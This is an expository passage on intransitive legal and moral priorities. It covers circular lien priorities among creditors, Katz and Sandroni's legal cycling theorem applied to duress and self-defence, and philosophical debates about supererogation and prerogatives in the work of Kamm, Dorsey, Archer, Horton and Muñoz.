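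Pennsylvania's old rule was to pay in order of time, which gives up C's priority over A. A recovers in full despite failing to record, and C, who did nothing wrong, receives nothing. A Pennsylvania court defended the rule in 1918 by arguing that C could not go ahead of A without also going ahead of B, who outranks C. That is true of any simple order of payment, but one could equally say that A cannot go ahead of B without also going ahead of C, who outranks A.

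Dixon's formula gives B and C what they could expect when they lent, but A's share falls as the asset sells for more. A would collect all of the proceeds from a $60,000 sale, $20,000 from a $100,000 sale and nothing from a $120,000 sale. A therefore has a reason to sell at a low price if it controls the sale, while B and C have a reason to push up the bidding if there is an auction.

Scholars tried to repair the formula in the 1930s. Carville Benson pointed out that everyone in a circle ranks behind someone, so A's expectations deserve the same treatment as B's and C's. His version gives everyone an equal share when the three claims are equal, but when they are unequal, a creditor's share can still fall as the fund grows. Gilmore dismissed such formulas as a parlour game, and courts have largely ignored them.

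In the Bell Road case, three courts used three different methods. After an undisputed claim of $1,650, about $65,030 remained. The approximate results are:

| Court and method | Boenning | McCoy | Margolies and Jay Vending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court: order of time | $48,500 | $16,530 | $0 |
| Superior Court: Dixon's formula | $13,470 | $16,530 | $35,030 |
| Supreme Court: set aside Boenning's claim | $10,000 | $16,530 | $38,500 |

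(The last row assumes that Margolies's mortgage was valid, which Eagen told the trial court to check.) McCoy receives the same amount under every method, so the choice affects only Boenning and the two later creditors. Eagen preferred setting aside Boenning's claim because Dixon's formula can give the whole fund to the party most at fault. He limited the ruling to circles caused by a failure to file.

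### Deals that reopen the circle

Even a settled method may not determine what the creditors receive because, as Wood points out, two of them can agree to remove one claim and so change the ranking. Suppose the court will set aside A's claim for C, leaving A with nothing. If A gives up its claim before the court decides, only B and C remain, and B collects $60,000 instead of $40,000. B could offer A $10,000 to do this, and both would gain at C's expense. C could then offer A $15,000 to keep the claim. B and C can each afford to bid up to $20,000. At that price, A has $20,000 and B and C have $40,000 each, the same division as under Dixon's formula.

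Whether such deals threaten every method, as Wood argues, depends on the amounts. With a fund of $100,000 and three claims of $60,000, two creditors can collect at most $60,000 between them by dropping one of their claims. Any two already receive at least that much under proportional division or Dixon's formula, so they would gain nothing. If each claim were for $100,000, two creditors could take the entire fund by dropping one of their claims, and proportional division would no longer be safe from such deals.

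### Legislatures that have changed their rules

Some legislatures have prevented particular circles by changing the rule for one of the pairs. In the *Federal Tax Lien Act of 1966*, the US Congress ended the priority of federal tax liens over later property taxes. Those liens now rank behind local taxes based on the value of real property. Where state law puts those taxes ahead of mortgages, the order is city, mortgage lender, federal government.

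Another circle arises when a supplier retains a security interest in goods that become part of a building. In a 1995 Ontario case that Wood discusses, a supplier of kitchen cabinets had not registered its interest in the land records. The supplier outranked the existing first mortgage but not a later second mortgage, and the first mortgage outranked the second. The Ontario Court of Appeal made the first mortgage lender pay for the cabinets because it had sold the property with them inside. Wood objects that the loss then falls on whoever enforces first, which gives every creditor a reason to wait. Statutes in Saskatchewan and the Atlantic provinces break this circle by ranking the first mortgage first, the second mortgage next and the supplier last.

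Ontario has prevented another circle of priorities that can arise when a debtor changes its name. In other Canadian provinces with similar legislation, a lender who fails to update its registration loses priority to some later creditors but keeps it over a creditor who registered before the change. In Ontario, the lender loses priority to both. British Columbia has a special provision for one circle involving charges on land.

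The US Bankruptcy Code breaks a circle involving the trustee, who collects a bankrupt's assets for the creditors generally. Suppose the first lender's security is invalid against the trustee, but the second lender's is valid. The Code lets the trustee take over the first lender's place and so come ahead of the second. In Canada, Wood argues, the first lender's security disappears instead, which breaks the circle by putting the second lender ahead of the trustee.

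Wood generally advises legislators to avoid rules that depend on what a creditor knew, and rules under which a creditor loses priority over only some rivals because of an omission. Such rules can still be worth keeping. In most Canadian provinces, a lender whose registration lapses has thirty days to restore its old priority over existing rivals, though not over anyone who registered in the meantime. Saskatchewan's law reform commission foresaw that this could create a circle but judged the alternative worse, and the time limit keeps such circles rare.

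## Duress: the manuscript, the burns and the bank robbery

In the buyer and creditor cases, the law decides who wins in every pair. In some criminal cases, the law settles only one of three pairs, and a person's own preferences settle the other two in a way that completes the cycle. Katz and Sandroni's main example is duress, a defence for people who commit a crime because someone threatens them with serious harm.

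Suppose a writer treasures a manuscript he has worked on for years. On three different occasions he faces these choices:

| Choice | How it arises | What the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Join a bank robbery or suffer burns | Gangsters will burn him unless he helps them | Either |
| Suffer burns or lose the manuscript | His house is on fire with the manuscript inside | Either |
| Lose the manuscript or join the robbery | Gangsters will destroy it unless he helps them | He must lose the manuscript |

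The last verdict holds no matter how much he loves the manuscript, because a threat to property does not support the defence of duress. According to *Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, every authority recognising duress in England and Wales has involved a threat of death or serious injury.

The law here is weakly intransitive. He may rob the bank to avoid burns, and he may accept burns to avoid losing the manuscript, but he may not rob the bank to avoid losing the manuscript. Since only one of the three pairs yields a requirement, there is no strict cycle. There is also no prohibition dilemma if the gangsters let him choose among all three. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, hold that he must then refuse to rob the bank but may either suffer the pain or give up his property, as non-dominance also implies.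 The law violates only Sen's property beta, because adding the loss of the manuscript to the choice between robbery and burns rules out the robbery but not the burns.

If the writer would rather rob than be burned, and rather be burned than lose the manuscript, his choices form a circle even though his preferences are orderly and he never breaks the law. He joins the robbery to avoid burns, runs into the fire to save the manuscript, and lets the gangsters destroy the manuscript because the law forbids robbing to save it.

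Only one of the six rankings of the three options has this effect. For example, a writer who dreaded burns most and the robbery least would choose losing the manuscript over both of the others, and the robbery over burns, which is a consistent order.

### Interests that their owner may give up

Katz and Sandroni begin their diagnosis with the interests at stake. The law ranks the writer's physical safety above the bank's interest in not being robbed, and the bank's interest above the writer's interest in his manuscript. This ranking is transitive. If the law always required people to protect the higher interest, it would rank losing the manuscript first, joining the robbery second and suffering burns last, and nobody's choices would form a cycle.

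But such a law would oblige the writer to help rob the bank rather than be burned, and would forbid him to run into the fire. The actual law lets him give up his own higher interest for a lower one. He may risk burns to save his manuscript because both the body and the manuscript are his, but he may not help rob the bank to save it. The law therefore treats his physical safety as a prerogative, permitting him to protect himself without requiring him to.

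Suppose the law *required* the writer to join the robbery rather than be burned, and the other two verdicts stayed the same. He would still be free to accept burns to save his manuscript. If he preferred burns to losing it, he would choose burns over the loss, the loss over the robbery, and the robbery over burns, so his choices would still form a cycle.

Three other doctrines have the same structure:

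- *Self-defence.* A person may seriously injure an attacker to avoid serious injury, and may accept serious injury to save a manuscript, but may not seriously injure someone to save the manuscript.
- *Necessity.* A climber who lacks the equipment for a safe descent may climb anyway, and at the top he may break into a cabin for equipment rather than risk death. He may not break in beforehand merely to avoid giving up the climb.
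- *Negligence.* An injured athlete may play on at the risk of permanent injury, and an ambulance may then endanger bystanders by racing to prevent that injury. Nobody may drive in the same way just to bring equipment that would let the athlete finish the game.

### The Legal Cycling Theorem

Katz and Sandroni generalise from these examples. Take a finite set of at least three options, and a law-abiding citizen who ranks them all without ties. From any pair, she picks the legal option, or the one she prefers if both are legal. The *Legal Cycling Theorem* is as follows:

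A legal system leads some such citizen to choose in a circle if and only if it is not option-stratified.

An option-stratified system, as before, gives each option a number and requires the highest number available. Katz and Sandroni's proof constructs these numbers from the longest chain of options in which each is required over the next. A shorter proof takes three steps:

1. *An option-stratified law produces no circles.* Suppose the citizen picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. She picks only legal options, so A's number is at least B's, B's is at least C's, and C's is at least A's. The three numbers must be equal, which means the law leaves her free in every pair. Her choices then simply follow her preferences, and those contain no circle.
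2. *If no citizen chooses in a circle, permission passes along chains.* Suppose A is permitted against B, and B against C, but C is required over A. A citizen who prefers A to B and B to C then chooses in a circle, as the writer does. If no citizen does, A must be permitted against C.
3. *The law is then option-stratified.* Count one option as at least as high as another if it is permitted against it. Every pair contains a permitted option, so this ranking is complete, and by step 2 it is transitive. It can therefore be written as a column of numbers.

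(It is enough to consider circles of three, because any longer circle of choices implies one.)

The theorem is about what *some* possible citizen would choose, so it does not show how often people's choices form a cycle. One weakly intransitive triple among thousands of options is enough for a legal system to fail the test. In the duress case, the cycle arises only for people who would rather be burned than lose a possession and would rather help rob a bank than be burned.

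### Judging threats by what they cost the victim

One might blame the circle on the law's rigid assumption that bodies matter more than belongings. Courts could instead ask how bad the threatened harm would be for the particular defendant. The writer could then plead duress if gangsters threatened to destroy his manuscript, but not if they threatened to burn him. He would accept burns rather than rob the bank, rob the bank rather than lose the manuscript, and accept burns rather than lose the manuscript, so his choices would no longer form a circle.

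Katz and Sandroni argue that a closely related circle replaces it. Suppose the writer must risk either his body or his manuscript. Since he cares more about the manuscript, we would expect him to risk his body. But under the new rule, a threat to the manuscript would entitle him to join the robbery, while a threat to his body would not. He may therefore prefer to risk the manuscript. He now seems to choose burns over the robbery, the robbery over losing the manuscript, and risking the manuscript over risking burns.

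In the last step, he puts the manuscript at risk because he expects to save it by robbing the bank, which he prefers to either harm. He is not really choosing to lose the manuscript rather than be burned. With the original three options, the reform prevents circles for everyone. If only one of the two harms is bad enough to excuse the robbery, it is the one the person dreads more, and he will choose the milder harm over both other options. If both harms excuse the robbery, he follows his preferences, and if neither does, he will choose either harm over the robbery.

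The reform would create a loophole, because people could acquire permission to commit crimes by leaving whatever they treasure most within reach of criminals. It would also depart greatly from English law, where, according to the CPS, the defence fails if a sober person of reasonable firmness would have resisted the threat.

### Making the law option-stratified

By the theorem, a legal system is safe from circles only if it is option-stratified. In the duress case, changing a single verdict can achieve this in three ways:

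- *Abolish duress.* Suffering burns and losing the manuscript then rank equally, and the robbery ranks below both.
- *Extend duress to treasured property.* All three options then rank equally.
- *Forbid the writer to suffer burns for his manuscript.* Losing the manuscript then ranks first, and the other two rank equally below it.

Each has an obvious drawback. Depending on which is chosen, a person threatened with burning would have no defence, a person could rob a bank to save his papers, or the law would stop people from taking risks for things they love.

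Katz and Sandroni call the general difficulty the *nonresponsiveness problem*. Suppose three options affect only the person choosing. One is worth a million dollars to him, another is worth one dollar, and the third would leave him worse off. If the law lets him choose freely among them, an option-stratified system must rank them equally. Now add a fourth option that would spare someone else a risk. The law must either allow him to choose any of the first three over the fourth or forbid him to choose any of them over it. If he may expose another person to the risk for a million dollars, he may also do so for one dollar, or even at a loss.

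This argument needs only two modest assumptions: that the law leaves people free to make some choices that affect only themselves, and that how much a person stands to lose affects what he may do to others. A lawmaker could keep the second assumption by abandoning the first and requiring everyone to take the million dollars. A legal system that always demanded the best overall outcome would work this way. Few people would want to live under it, but it shows that an option-stratified law can take account of benefits if it dictates private choices.

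The two assumptions can also conflict when all the options are available at once. In another of Katz and Sandroni's examples, a man can save only one of three things from damage: his own body, a venerable cathedral, or a gadget that only he cares about. He may choose freely between his body and the gadget, and between his body and the cathedral, but he must save the cathedral rather than the gadget. If he could save any of the three, may he save the gadget? One could argue that he may, because he is allowed to let the cathedral suffer to save himself, and he may then choose between his body and his gadget. Or one could argue that if he lets the cathedral suffer, he must at least protect himself.

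Non-dominance supports the stricter answer, since he can still save the cathedral and is required to save it over the gadget. The permissive answer also violates contraction consistency, because he may save the gadget when all three options are open but not when the cathedral and the gadget are the only options. This is a reason to prefer the stricter answer, though the appeal to privacy is not foolish.

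### The loan shark

The duress case also offers an opportunity to someone who plans ahead. The writer wants to save his manuscript by committing a crime, which the law forbids. Katz and Sandroni describe how he might do it anyway:

1. Gangsters threaten to destroy the manuscript unless he helps with a crime.
2. He borrows money from a loan shark and pays them to leave him alone.
3. He cannot repay the loan, and the loan shark threatens to hurt him badly unless he commits a serious crime.
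4. He commits the crime and pleads duress, since he is now avoiding physical harm.

He has in effect committed a crime to save the manuscript, which the law did not allow. He first risked his body for the manuscript and then committed a crime to protect his body, and the law permits each of these exchanges on its own. The climber can do the same by climbing first and then breaking into the cabin.

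Katz and Sandroni admit that the example is contrived but expect more realistic ones to exist. Their later article gives some, in which people make a forbidden option legal by removing a permitted one. A debtor who can pay from ordinary savings has to do so, but if he first moves the savings into a pension that creditors cannot touch, he is allowed to leave the debt unpaid. A foreigner in the United States who could live quietly at home has no right to stay, but he may gain one by publicly criticising his own government, because he can then no longer return safely.

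### How English courts treat self-inflicted duress

The loan-shark manoeuvre would almost certainly fail in England. In *R v Cole* (1994), as described by the CPS, a loan shark threatened a man and his girlfriend with serious violence unless the man repaid a debt. The man robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal rejected his defence of duress because the loan shark had demanded money but had never told him to commit a crime. In *R v Batchelor* (2013), the defendant had committed tax fraud to pay people who were threatening him. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, the trial judge rejected duress for the same reason, and added that the defendant could have evaded the threats by going to the police at any time over two and a half years.

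Katz and Sandroni's loan shark demands a specific crime, so the writer would pass the test in *Cole*. But he would fail a different test, because a person who voluntarily exposes himself to the risk of threats cannot rely on them as a defence. The House of Lords considered this rule in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). The defendant had worked as a driver and minder for a woman running an escort agency. He said her boyfriend, who had a reputation for violence, had threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a house. The trial judge had asked the jury whether the defendant had voluntarily put himself in a position where he *knew* he was likely to face threats.

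Lord Bingham made the rule stricter in the best-known passage of *R v Hasan*, holding that the defence is lost if the defendant knew *or ought reasonably to have known* that his criminal associates might use compulsion. The defendant need not have foreseen that they would make him commit crimes. New Law Journal's *Criminal Law* (2008) reports a further ruling, *R v Ali*, that the test depends on the foreseeable risk of violent threats, not on the kind of activity the threatener is engaged in. A writer who borrows from a loan shark in order to be threatened with violence plainly foresees such a threat.

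This rule stops the writer from profiting, but it does not change the verdicts on the three original pairs. If gangsters threaten him unexpectedly, he may still rob the bank to avoid burns but not to save the manuscript. Whether the robbery is legal now depends on how he came to face the choice as well as on his alternatives.

The rule also applies to people who were not trying to exploit a loophole. The defendant in *Regina v Harmer* (2001) owed money to his drug supplier, who forced him to commit crimes. He said he had never foreseen such a demand, but the Court of Appeal held that this made no difference. In *Regina v Heath* (1999), the defendant also lost the defence, although the threats came from someone who had bought his debt from a drug dealer. The law required both men to endure any threat they could not escape, which is harsh if the threats were real.

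### Can the law prevent every manoeuvre?

Katz and Sandroni argue in their later article that rules against evasion always leave something to exploit. If courts look back one step to see whether a defendant created his own predicament, someone planning to evade the rule can start one step earlier. For example, a debtor who favours certain creditors just before bankruptcy may have the payments reversed, but can often avoid this by paying them long enough in advance.

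They prove that a law cannot be evaded in any way if and only if it is *strict*, meaning that each act is either always legal or never legal, regardless of the alternatives. If an act is legal in one situation and illegal in another, a person who can choose between the situations can pick the one where the act is legal.

One example shows how harsh a law would be if no one could evade it. A criminal threatens to reveal a woman's secrets unless she opens a safe. She destroys the key, and he becomes so enraged that he attacks her. She could not lawfully have killed him to keep her secrets. A law that cannot be evaded would also forbid her to kill him to save herself from the attack, because her own act brought it about.

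This result relies on a very broad definition of evasion that includes any choice leading to a situation with different legal options, whatever the person intended or foresaw. The English rule on duress depends on what the defendant ought to have foreseen, so courts can refuse the defence to the writer and still allow it to a stranger whom gangsters seize in the street. They will miss some planners who conceal what they expected, but that is a much smaller defect than having to abolish duress and self-defence, and the theorem is no reason for courts to aim for perfection.

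### Objections to the theorem and its examples

The duress example depends on treating an act as legal whenever the person has a defence. The CPS explains that the crucial question in duress is whether the defendant can be *excused*, not whether the act was justified. If so, one could say that the writer still ought to refuse to rob the bank, and that the law merely does not punish him for giving in. The law's requirements would then be transitive, with burns and the loss of the manuscript ranked equally and the robbery below both, and the intransitivity would lie only in what the law punishes.

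Self-defence is a better example in this respect, since lawyers usually regard it as a justification. So is necessity in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. Sandroni and Katz (2023), in *The Leveling Axiom*, quote its provision that conduct is "justifiable" if it avoids a greater harm than the law in question seeks to prevent. The pattern therefore holds even if duress is only an excuse.

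Another objection predates the theorem. In an earlier book, *Why the Law Is So Perverse*, Katz compared legal principles to voters, whose majority decisions can be cyclic. In *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, a review of the book, Levmore doubts that the comparison holds for a single decision-maker, who could stay consistent by assigning points to the options. But under the theorem, a law that gave every option a fixed number of points and required the highest-scoring one would be option-stratified, so it would avoid cycles but face the nonresponsiveness problem. Knowing which option has the most points is not enough to determine how far a person may depart from it for his own sake.

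*More Random Hypocrisy*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, criticizes a different feature of the book. It groups the book with theories that treat hypocrisy as mainly an accidental by-product of combining several considerations. Feddersen, Katz and Sandroni (2024), in *The Law-Decision Game*, have since described how a lawmaker could produce circular choices on purpose. In their example, a parent wants a teenager not to drink, but would rather he drank at home than drank and drove. The teenager's preferences are the reverse, and the parent can impose only a limited punishment.

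To put numbers on this, suppose not drinking is worth 0 to the teenager, drinking at home 2, and drinking and driving 4, and that the punishment costs him 3. The parent's best policy has these results:

| Options open to the teenager | What the parent punishes | What the teenager does |
|---|---|---|
| Not drinking, or drinking at home | drinking at home | doesn't drink |
| Drinking at home, or drinking and driving | drinking and driving | drinks at home |
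| Not drinking, or drinking and driving | drinking and driving | drinks and drives anyway |
| All three | drinking and driving only | drinks at home |

The choices from pairs form a circle, although both people are rational and the parent has chosen the best available rules. With all three options open, punishing drinking at home as well would backfire, because the teenager would then drink and drive. A punishment greater than 4 would remove the circle, because he would then not drink whenever that was an option, and would drink at home if the only alternative was drinking and driving. Unlike the writer's circle, which arises even though the writer always obeys the law, this one requires the teenager to break the rules when the punishment is too weak to stop him.

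## A promise, a costly rescue and the option of doing nothing

The law allows the manuscript writer to protect his body but does not oblige him to, and ordinary morality seems to contain a similar permission. Kamm (1985), in *Supererogation and Obligation*, noticed that it leads to the same kind of intransitivity among moral duties. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way you pass a collapsing building with a stranger trapped inside. You could hold open an escape route until the stranger gets out, but this would crush both your arms. You could also walk on to lunch, or sit on a bench and do nothing. (Kamm's rescuer gives up a kidney. The building comes from a later puzzle by Joe Horton, which turns out to matter for Kamm's.)

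Most people would judge the pairs as follows:

- *The bench or the rescue.* If you can no longer get to lunch, you may do either. Saving the stranger would be splendid, but morality does not demand both your arms.
- *The rescue or lunch.* Again you may do either. Saving a life is a good enough reason to break a lunch promise, but you don't have to give up your arms for it.
- *Lunch or the bench.* You must keep your promise.

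Self-protection seems to outrank the rescue, the rescue the promise, and the promise self-protection, but Kamm distinguishes between what *may* take precedence over something else and what *must*. Your safety may take precedence over the rescue, and the rescue may take precedence over the promise, but only the promise's precedence over self-protection is required. The cycle would be strict only if you were forbidden to sacrifice your arms when you could sit on the bench instead, and forbidden to go to lunch when you could save the stranger instead. Neither is forbidden, so the case is only weakly intransitive. If all three options are open, you may go to lunch or save the stranger, but you may not sit on the bench. As in the duress case, someone with orderly preferences could still make cyclic choices.

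The puzzle is how the three verdicts can all be right. If your arms matter enough to excuse you from saving a life, and saving a life matters enough to excuse you from keeping a promise, you would expect your arms to excuse you from keeping the promise too.

### A car, a beating and ten lives

Dorsey (2013), in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, raises the same difficulty with separate choices made by different people. Gus inherits some money. He could buy a car, which would let him see more of his partner, or give the money to a charity that would save ten lives. It seems permissible for him to buy the car. It also seems permissible to beat up an innocent man if this is the only way to save ten lives. But it is certainly impermissible for Stan to get the same car by beating up Jerry and taking his inheritance.

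Dorsey argues that these verdicts conflict. If wanting a car justifies acting against one moral reason, it should also justify acting against any moral reason that is no stronger. The reason not to beat Jerry is no stronger than the reason to save ten people, since saving ten people would justify the beating. So Stan should be free to beat Jerry up for a car. Raising the number of lives to a hundred makes little difference. Many people would say that Gus could still keep his money, and it would be absurd to deny that saving a hundred people justifies a beating.

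In *Parity, Moral Options, and the Weights of Reasons*, Tucker uses realistic figures for the choice. The car costs $17,000, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2020 that one malaria programme saved a child's life for every $3,373 it received, so the price of the car could save about five children. Tucker assumes the buyer has already made a sufficient effort to help others. Tucker traces puzzles of this kind to a 1982 article by Derek Parfit and thinks Dorsey's version is harder to solve than Kamm's.

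Muñoz combines Dorsey's cases into one choice. You can beat up a man called Roy and buy a car with his money, beat him up and use the money to save ten people, or leave him alone. The verdicts are supposed to match those about lunch: you may buy the car rather than save the ten, and save the ten rather than leave Roy alone, but you may not beat him up for a car.

But combining the cases changes one of them. Gus's money was his own, whereas the car and the donation would now both be paid for with money taken from Roy. If the beating were unavoidable and the only question were how to spend the cash, a robber could hardly claim a right to spend it on himself while ten people died. If he has to save the ten, buying the car loses to both of the other options and the intransitivity disappears. Dorsey's separate cases still challenge the idea that every reason has a single strength, but Roy's case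 is a less convincing example than Kamm's of intransitive verdicts on one set of options.

An example in Archer (2016), *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem*, holds up better when its cases are combined. Charlie, a student nurse, is leaving for his final exam when he finds an injured woman, Jane, on the pavement. He could drive her to hospital and retake the exam two months later, or call an ambulance and still reach the exam, but then she would recover more slowly. He may go to the exam. If his own car won't start, he may borrow his neighbour's without permission to take Jane to hospital, but not just to get to the exam. He would be giving up his own exam for Jane whichever car he used.

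### Rejecting one of the verdicts

Dorsey's solution is to deny that Gus is morally free to buy the car. On this view, morality always requires the act that the moral reasons support most strongly. But people are not always required, all things considered, to do what morality requires. Dorsey calls what a person has to do all things considered "rationally" required. An act goes beyond the call of duty when it is morally better than what the person is rationally required to do.

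If we apply this to Kamm's case, the rescue ranks first morally, lunch second and the bench third. The moral requirements are transitive, but you act immorally if you refuse to lose your arms for a stranger. Dorsey can soften this by adding that your refusal may still be rational.

The intransitivity may then return among rational permissions. As Archer points out, if Gus may rationally keep his money, and a person may rationally beat Jerry up to save ten people, it seems to follow that Stan may rationally beat Jerry up for a car. Leaving Jerry alone would then go beyond the call of duty, which is plainly wrong. Dorsey suggests that reasons of neighbourliness or etiquette, which might not be moral reasons, could count decisively against the beating. Archer replies that similar reasons would favour driving Jane to hospital, yet they don't seem to make it Charlie's duty. Dorsey falls back on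 the claim that calling Stan's attack rationally justified would be less bad than calling it morally justified. That may be true, but most people would reject both descriptions.

Portmore (2015), in *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, also keeps transitivity, but which verdicts he rejects depends on who the ten people are. His argument relies on an account of moral reasons under which we compare two acts by taking, for each act, the morally best course of life that includes it, and then asking which of the two lives we ought to prefer.

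Suppose first that the ten are distant strangers. The duty to help strangers leaves people free to choose when and how to help, so Gus may buy the car and help others later. But Portmore denies that anyone may commit the assault to save the ten. The best life includes saving a certain number of strangers, but balances this against justice, family and self-improvement. Someone determined to save ten more could do it by taking fewer overseas holidays, which would be better than committing the assault.

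Suppose instead that the ten are Gus's close relatives. Portmore thinks everyone has a duty to take any decent opportunity to save a close relative's life. Gus must then save the ten, so he may not buy the car. Either way, one of the verdicts that created the intransitivity is false.

In the first version, Portmore stipulates that the assault makes no difference to anything else the agent does, so the agent will take the same holidays either way. The ten strangers die because he could have saved ten others with less sacrifice, although he never will. This is hard to accept if one thinks that saving ten lives can justify a beating.

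Portmore concentrates on Dorsey's cases, and the approach fits Kamm's less well. If saving the trapped stranger is one of many ways to help people over a lifetime, you could do as much good later without losing your arms or breaking a promise, so seemingly you may not miss lunch to save the stranger. If instead saving someone in front of you is a duty like saving a relative, you may not sit on the bench even when the rescue is the only alternative. Both results are harder to believe than the intransitivity.

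### Separate strengths for each option

Kamm accepts all three verdicts and explains them by denying that a single scale determines which act may take precedence. Archer describes her explanation in terms of three points of view:

- *Personal interests and goals.* You may stay out of the building because people matter as ends in themselves, which gives them some freedom to pursue their own aims.
- *The overall good.* You may miss lunch to save the stranger because this is best from an impartial point of view.
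- *The minimal standards of morality.* You may not miss lunch for the sake of the bench because it is important that everyone meets these standards.

None of these points of view dominates both of the others, so we have no reason to expect the permissions to be transitive. Archer objects that this gives up on finding a general connection between reasons and permissions, but admits that the objection would not trouble Kamm much, since she does not think morality has to have such a unified structure.

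Archer's own account is more systematic. It separates the strength with which reasons *require* an act from the strength with which they *justify* it, meaning make it permissible. An act is permissible if its justifying strength at least equals the requiring strength of every alternative. For Charlie's options, Archer suggests the following numbers:

| Act | Requiring strength | Justifying strength | Favouring strength |
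|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the exam | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Drive Jane to hospital | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the neighbour's car alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Charlie may go to the exam rather than drive Jane, since 5 is at least 5. He may drive her in his neighbour's car, since 10 is more than 8. But he may not take the car to the exam, since 5 is less than 8.

The last column shows how good each act is morally. Archer needs it because driving Jane to hospital is the best act, although leaving the car alone has greater requiring strength. This is because property rights are a matter of justice and helping Jane is a matter of beneficence. Justice is generally stricter, even when beneficence would do more good.

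Portmore rejects this solution because he thinks a moral reason that is better at justifying an act must be proportionately better at requiring it. Archer's distinction between justice and beneficence gives some reason to doubt that claim. A more serious problem appears if a second person is in the building.

### Two children in the building

In Joe Horton's *all or nothing problem* (2017), two children are about to die in a building. You can save one or both of them, but you will lose both arms either way. It seems that you may save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. It also seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. Yet saving one child is surely no worse than saving neither.

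These judgements conflict with the common assumption that there is always more reason to do a permissible act than a wrong one. They also make it hard to advise someone who won't save both children. *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* considers the principle that if only two options are permissible and you won't take one of them, you must take the other. In Horton's case, this principle implies that someone who won't save both children must let both die.

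Horton responds that a person who is willing to lose her arms has a duty to save both children, so it would be wrong for her to save neither. Kamm doubts that being willing to make a great sacrifice can turn it into a duty. If Kamm is right, a willing rescuer may still change her mind and save neither child.

No single scale with a cut-off can give the intuitive verdicts. Saving both is better than saving one, and saving one is at least as good as saving neither. If the cut-off is low enough to permit saving neither, it also permits saving one.

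*Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, by Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, illustrates that two strengths for each option are enough. Saving neither has a justifying strength of 15 and a requiring strength of 0. Saving one has 5 of each, and saving both has 10 of each. Saving both rules out saving one, because its requiring strength of 10 is greater than the justifying strength of saving one, which is 5. It does not rule out saving neither, which has a justifying strength of 15.

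So separate strengths can handle Kamm's three options, and they can handle Horton's. They fail when we combine the two cases. You can now go to lunch, sit on the bench, save one child or save both. Take these four verdicts on pairs:

1. You must go to lunch rather than sit on the bench. The requiring strength of lunch is therefore greater than the justifying strength of the bench.
2. You may sit on the bench rather than save both children. The justifying strength of the bench is therefore at least as great as the requiring strength of saving both.
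3. You must save both children rather than one. The requiring strength of saving both is therefore greater than the justifying strength of saving one.
4. You may save one child rather than go to lunch. The justifying strength of saving one is therefore at least as great as the requiring strength of lunch.

Together these make the requiring strength of lunch greater than itself, which is impossible, so no choice of numbers can preserve all the verdicts. A favouring strength does not help, because it does not affect what is permissible.

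Suppose, using Archer's numbers, that the bench has the strengths of the exam, saving one child has those of driving Jane, and lunch has those of leaving the car alone. To rule out saving only one child, saving both needs a requiring strength of more than 10. But a strength that high would also rule out the bench at 5 and lunch at 8, so you would have to lose your arms. If the requiring strength is low enough to leave you free to go to lunch, you are also free to save one child and needlessly let the other die. Muñoz raises this objection against both Kamm and Archer.

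### Prerogatives that depend on the alternative

Muñoz solves the problem by explaining why you may stay out of the building but may not miss lunch: "keeping the promise wouldn't crush my arms". You have a *prerogative* to sit on the bench rather than enter the building, because entering it would injure you, but you have none to sit on the bench rather than go to lunch, because neither would injure you. How much protection you have for sitting on the bench therefore depends on the alternative.

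A reason can help make an act a duty, whereas a prerogative can only help make it permissible. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz report that Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert compare prerogatives to friction, which cannot set an object moving but can stop other forces from moving it. Your prerogative to keep your arms can therefore stop the rescue from being a duty without making it any less good.

You may choose an option unless some alternative has more reason in its favour than the option's reason and prerogative combined. The prerogative is always a prerogative to choose the option *rather than* that alternative.

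Suppose that the reason for sitting on the bench has a weight of 1, the reason for going to lunch 3, and the reason for saving one person 5. You have a prerogative of 10 to choose an act that spares your arms over one that costs them, and no prerogative between acts that cost you the same. Kamm's three options then compare as follows:

| Option | Alternative | Reason for the alternative | Reason plus prerogative for the option | May you choose the option? |
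|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Rescue | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Yes |
| Bench | Lunch | 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | No |
| Lunch | Bench | 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Yes |
| Lunch | Rescue | 5 | 3 + 10 = 13 | Yes |
| Rescue | Bench | 1 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Yes |
| Rescue | Lunch | 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Yes |

When all three options are available, keeping your lunch promise and saving the stranger each pass both of their comparisons, and doing nothing fails one. You may therefore do either of the first two, as intuition suggests.

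Now suppose there are two children, and the reason to save both has a strength of 10. This rules out saving only one, because you lose your arms either way and 10 is more than 5. It does not rule out the bench or lunch, because the opposing reasons have strengths of 11 and 13. Lunch still rules out the bench. So you may go to lunch or save both children, but you may not choose the bench or save only one child. These verdicts could not all hold with fixed strengths, but here they are consistent.

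This account violates Sen's property beta, because the bench and the rescue are both permitted when they are the only options, but adding lunch makes the bench wrong and leaves the rescue permitted. Alpha and gamma still hold, as they always do when pairwise comparisons determine which options are permitted.

The requirements also cannot form a strict cycle. One act is required over another only if there is more reason for it, since a prerogative can only help the other act. Each requirement therefore leads to an act with more reason in its favour, so a chain of requirements can never return to its starting point. This depends on the amount of reason for each act being fixed. If reasons also varied with the alternative, as Mann holds that they do when people have competing claims to help, strict cycles could occur.

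### Rival explanations of the same verdicts

Seth Lazar and Christian Barry propose, roughly, that the reasons themselves change in Horton's case when a new option appears. When you can save both children, saving only one means letting the other die for nothing. This is a new moral reason against saving only one, and it makes doing so worse than saving neither.

Muñoz finds the proposal reasonable for Horton's case but argues it can't explain Kamm's. Once you can go to lunch, both the bench and the rescue become ways of breaking your promise. If that creates a new reason, it counts equally against both, yet only the bench becomes wrong. Muñoz also thinks we don't need reasons that change with the available options here. If alpha and gamma hold, we can always explain the verdicts by reasons and prerogatives that stay the same.

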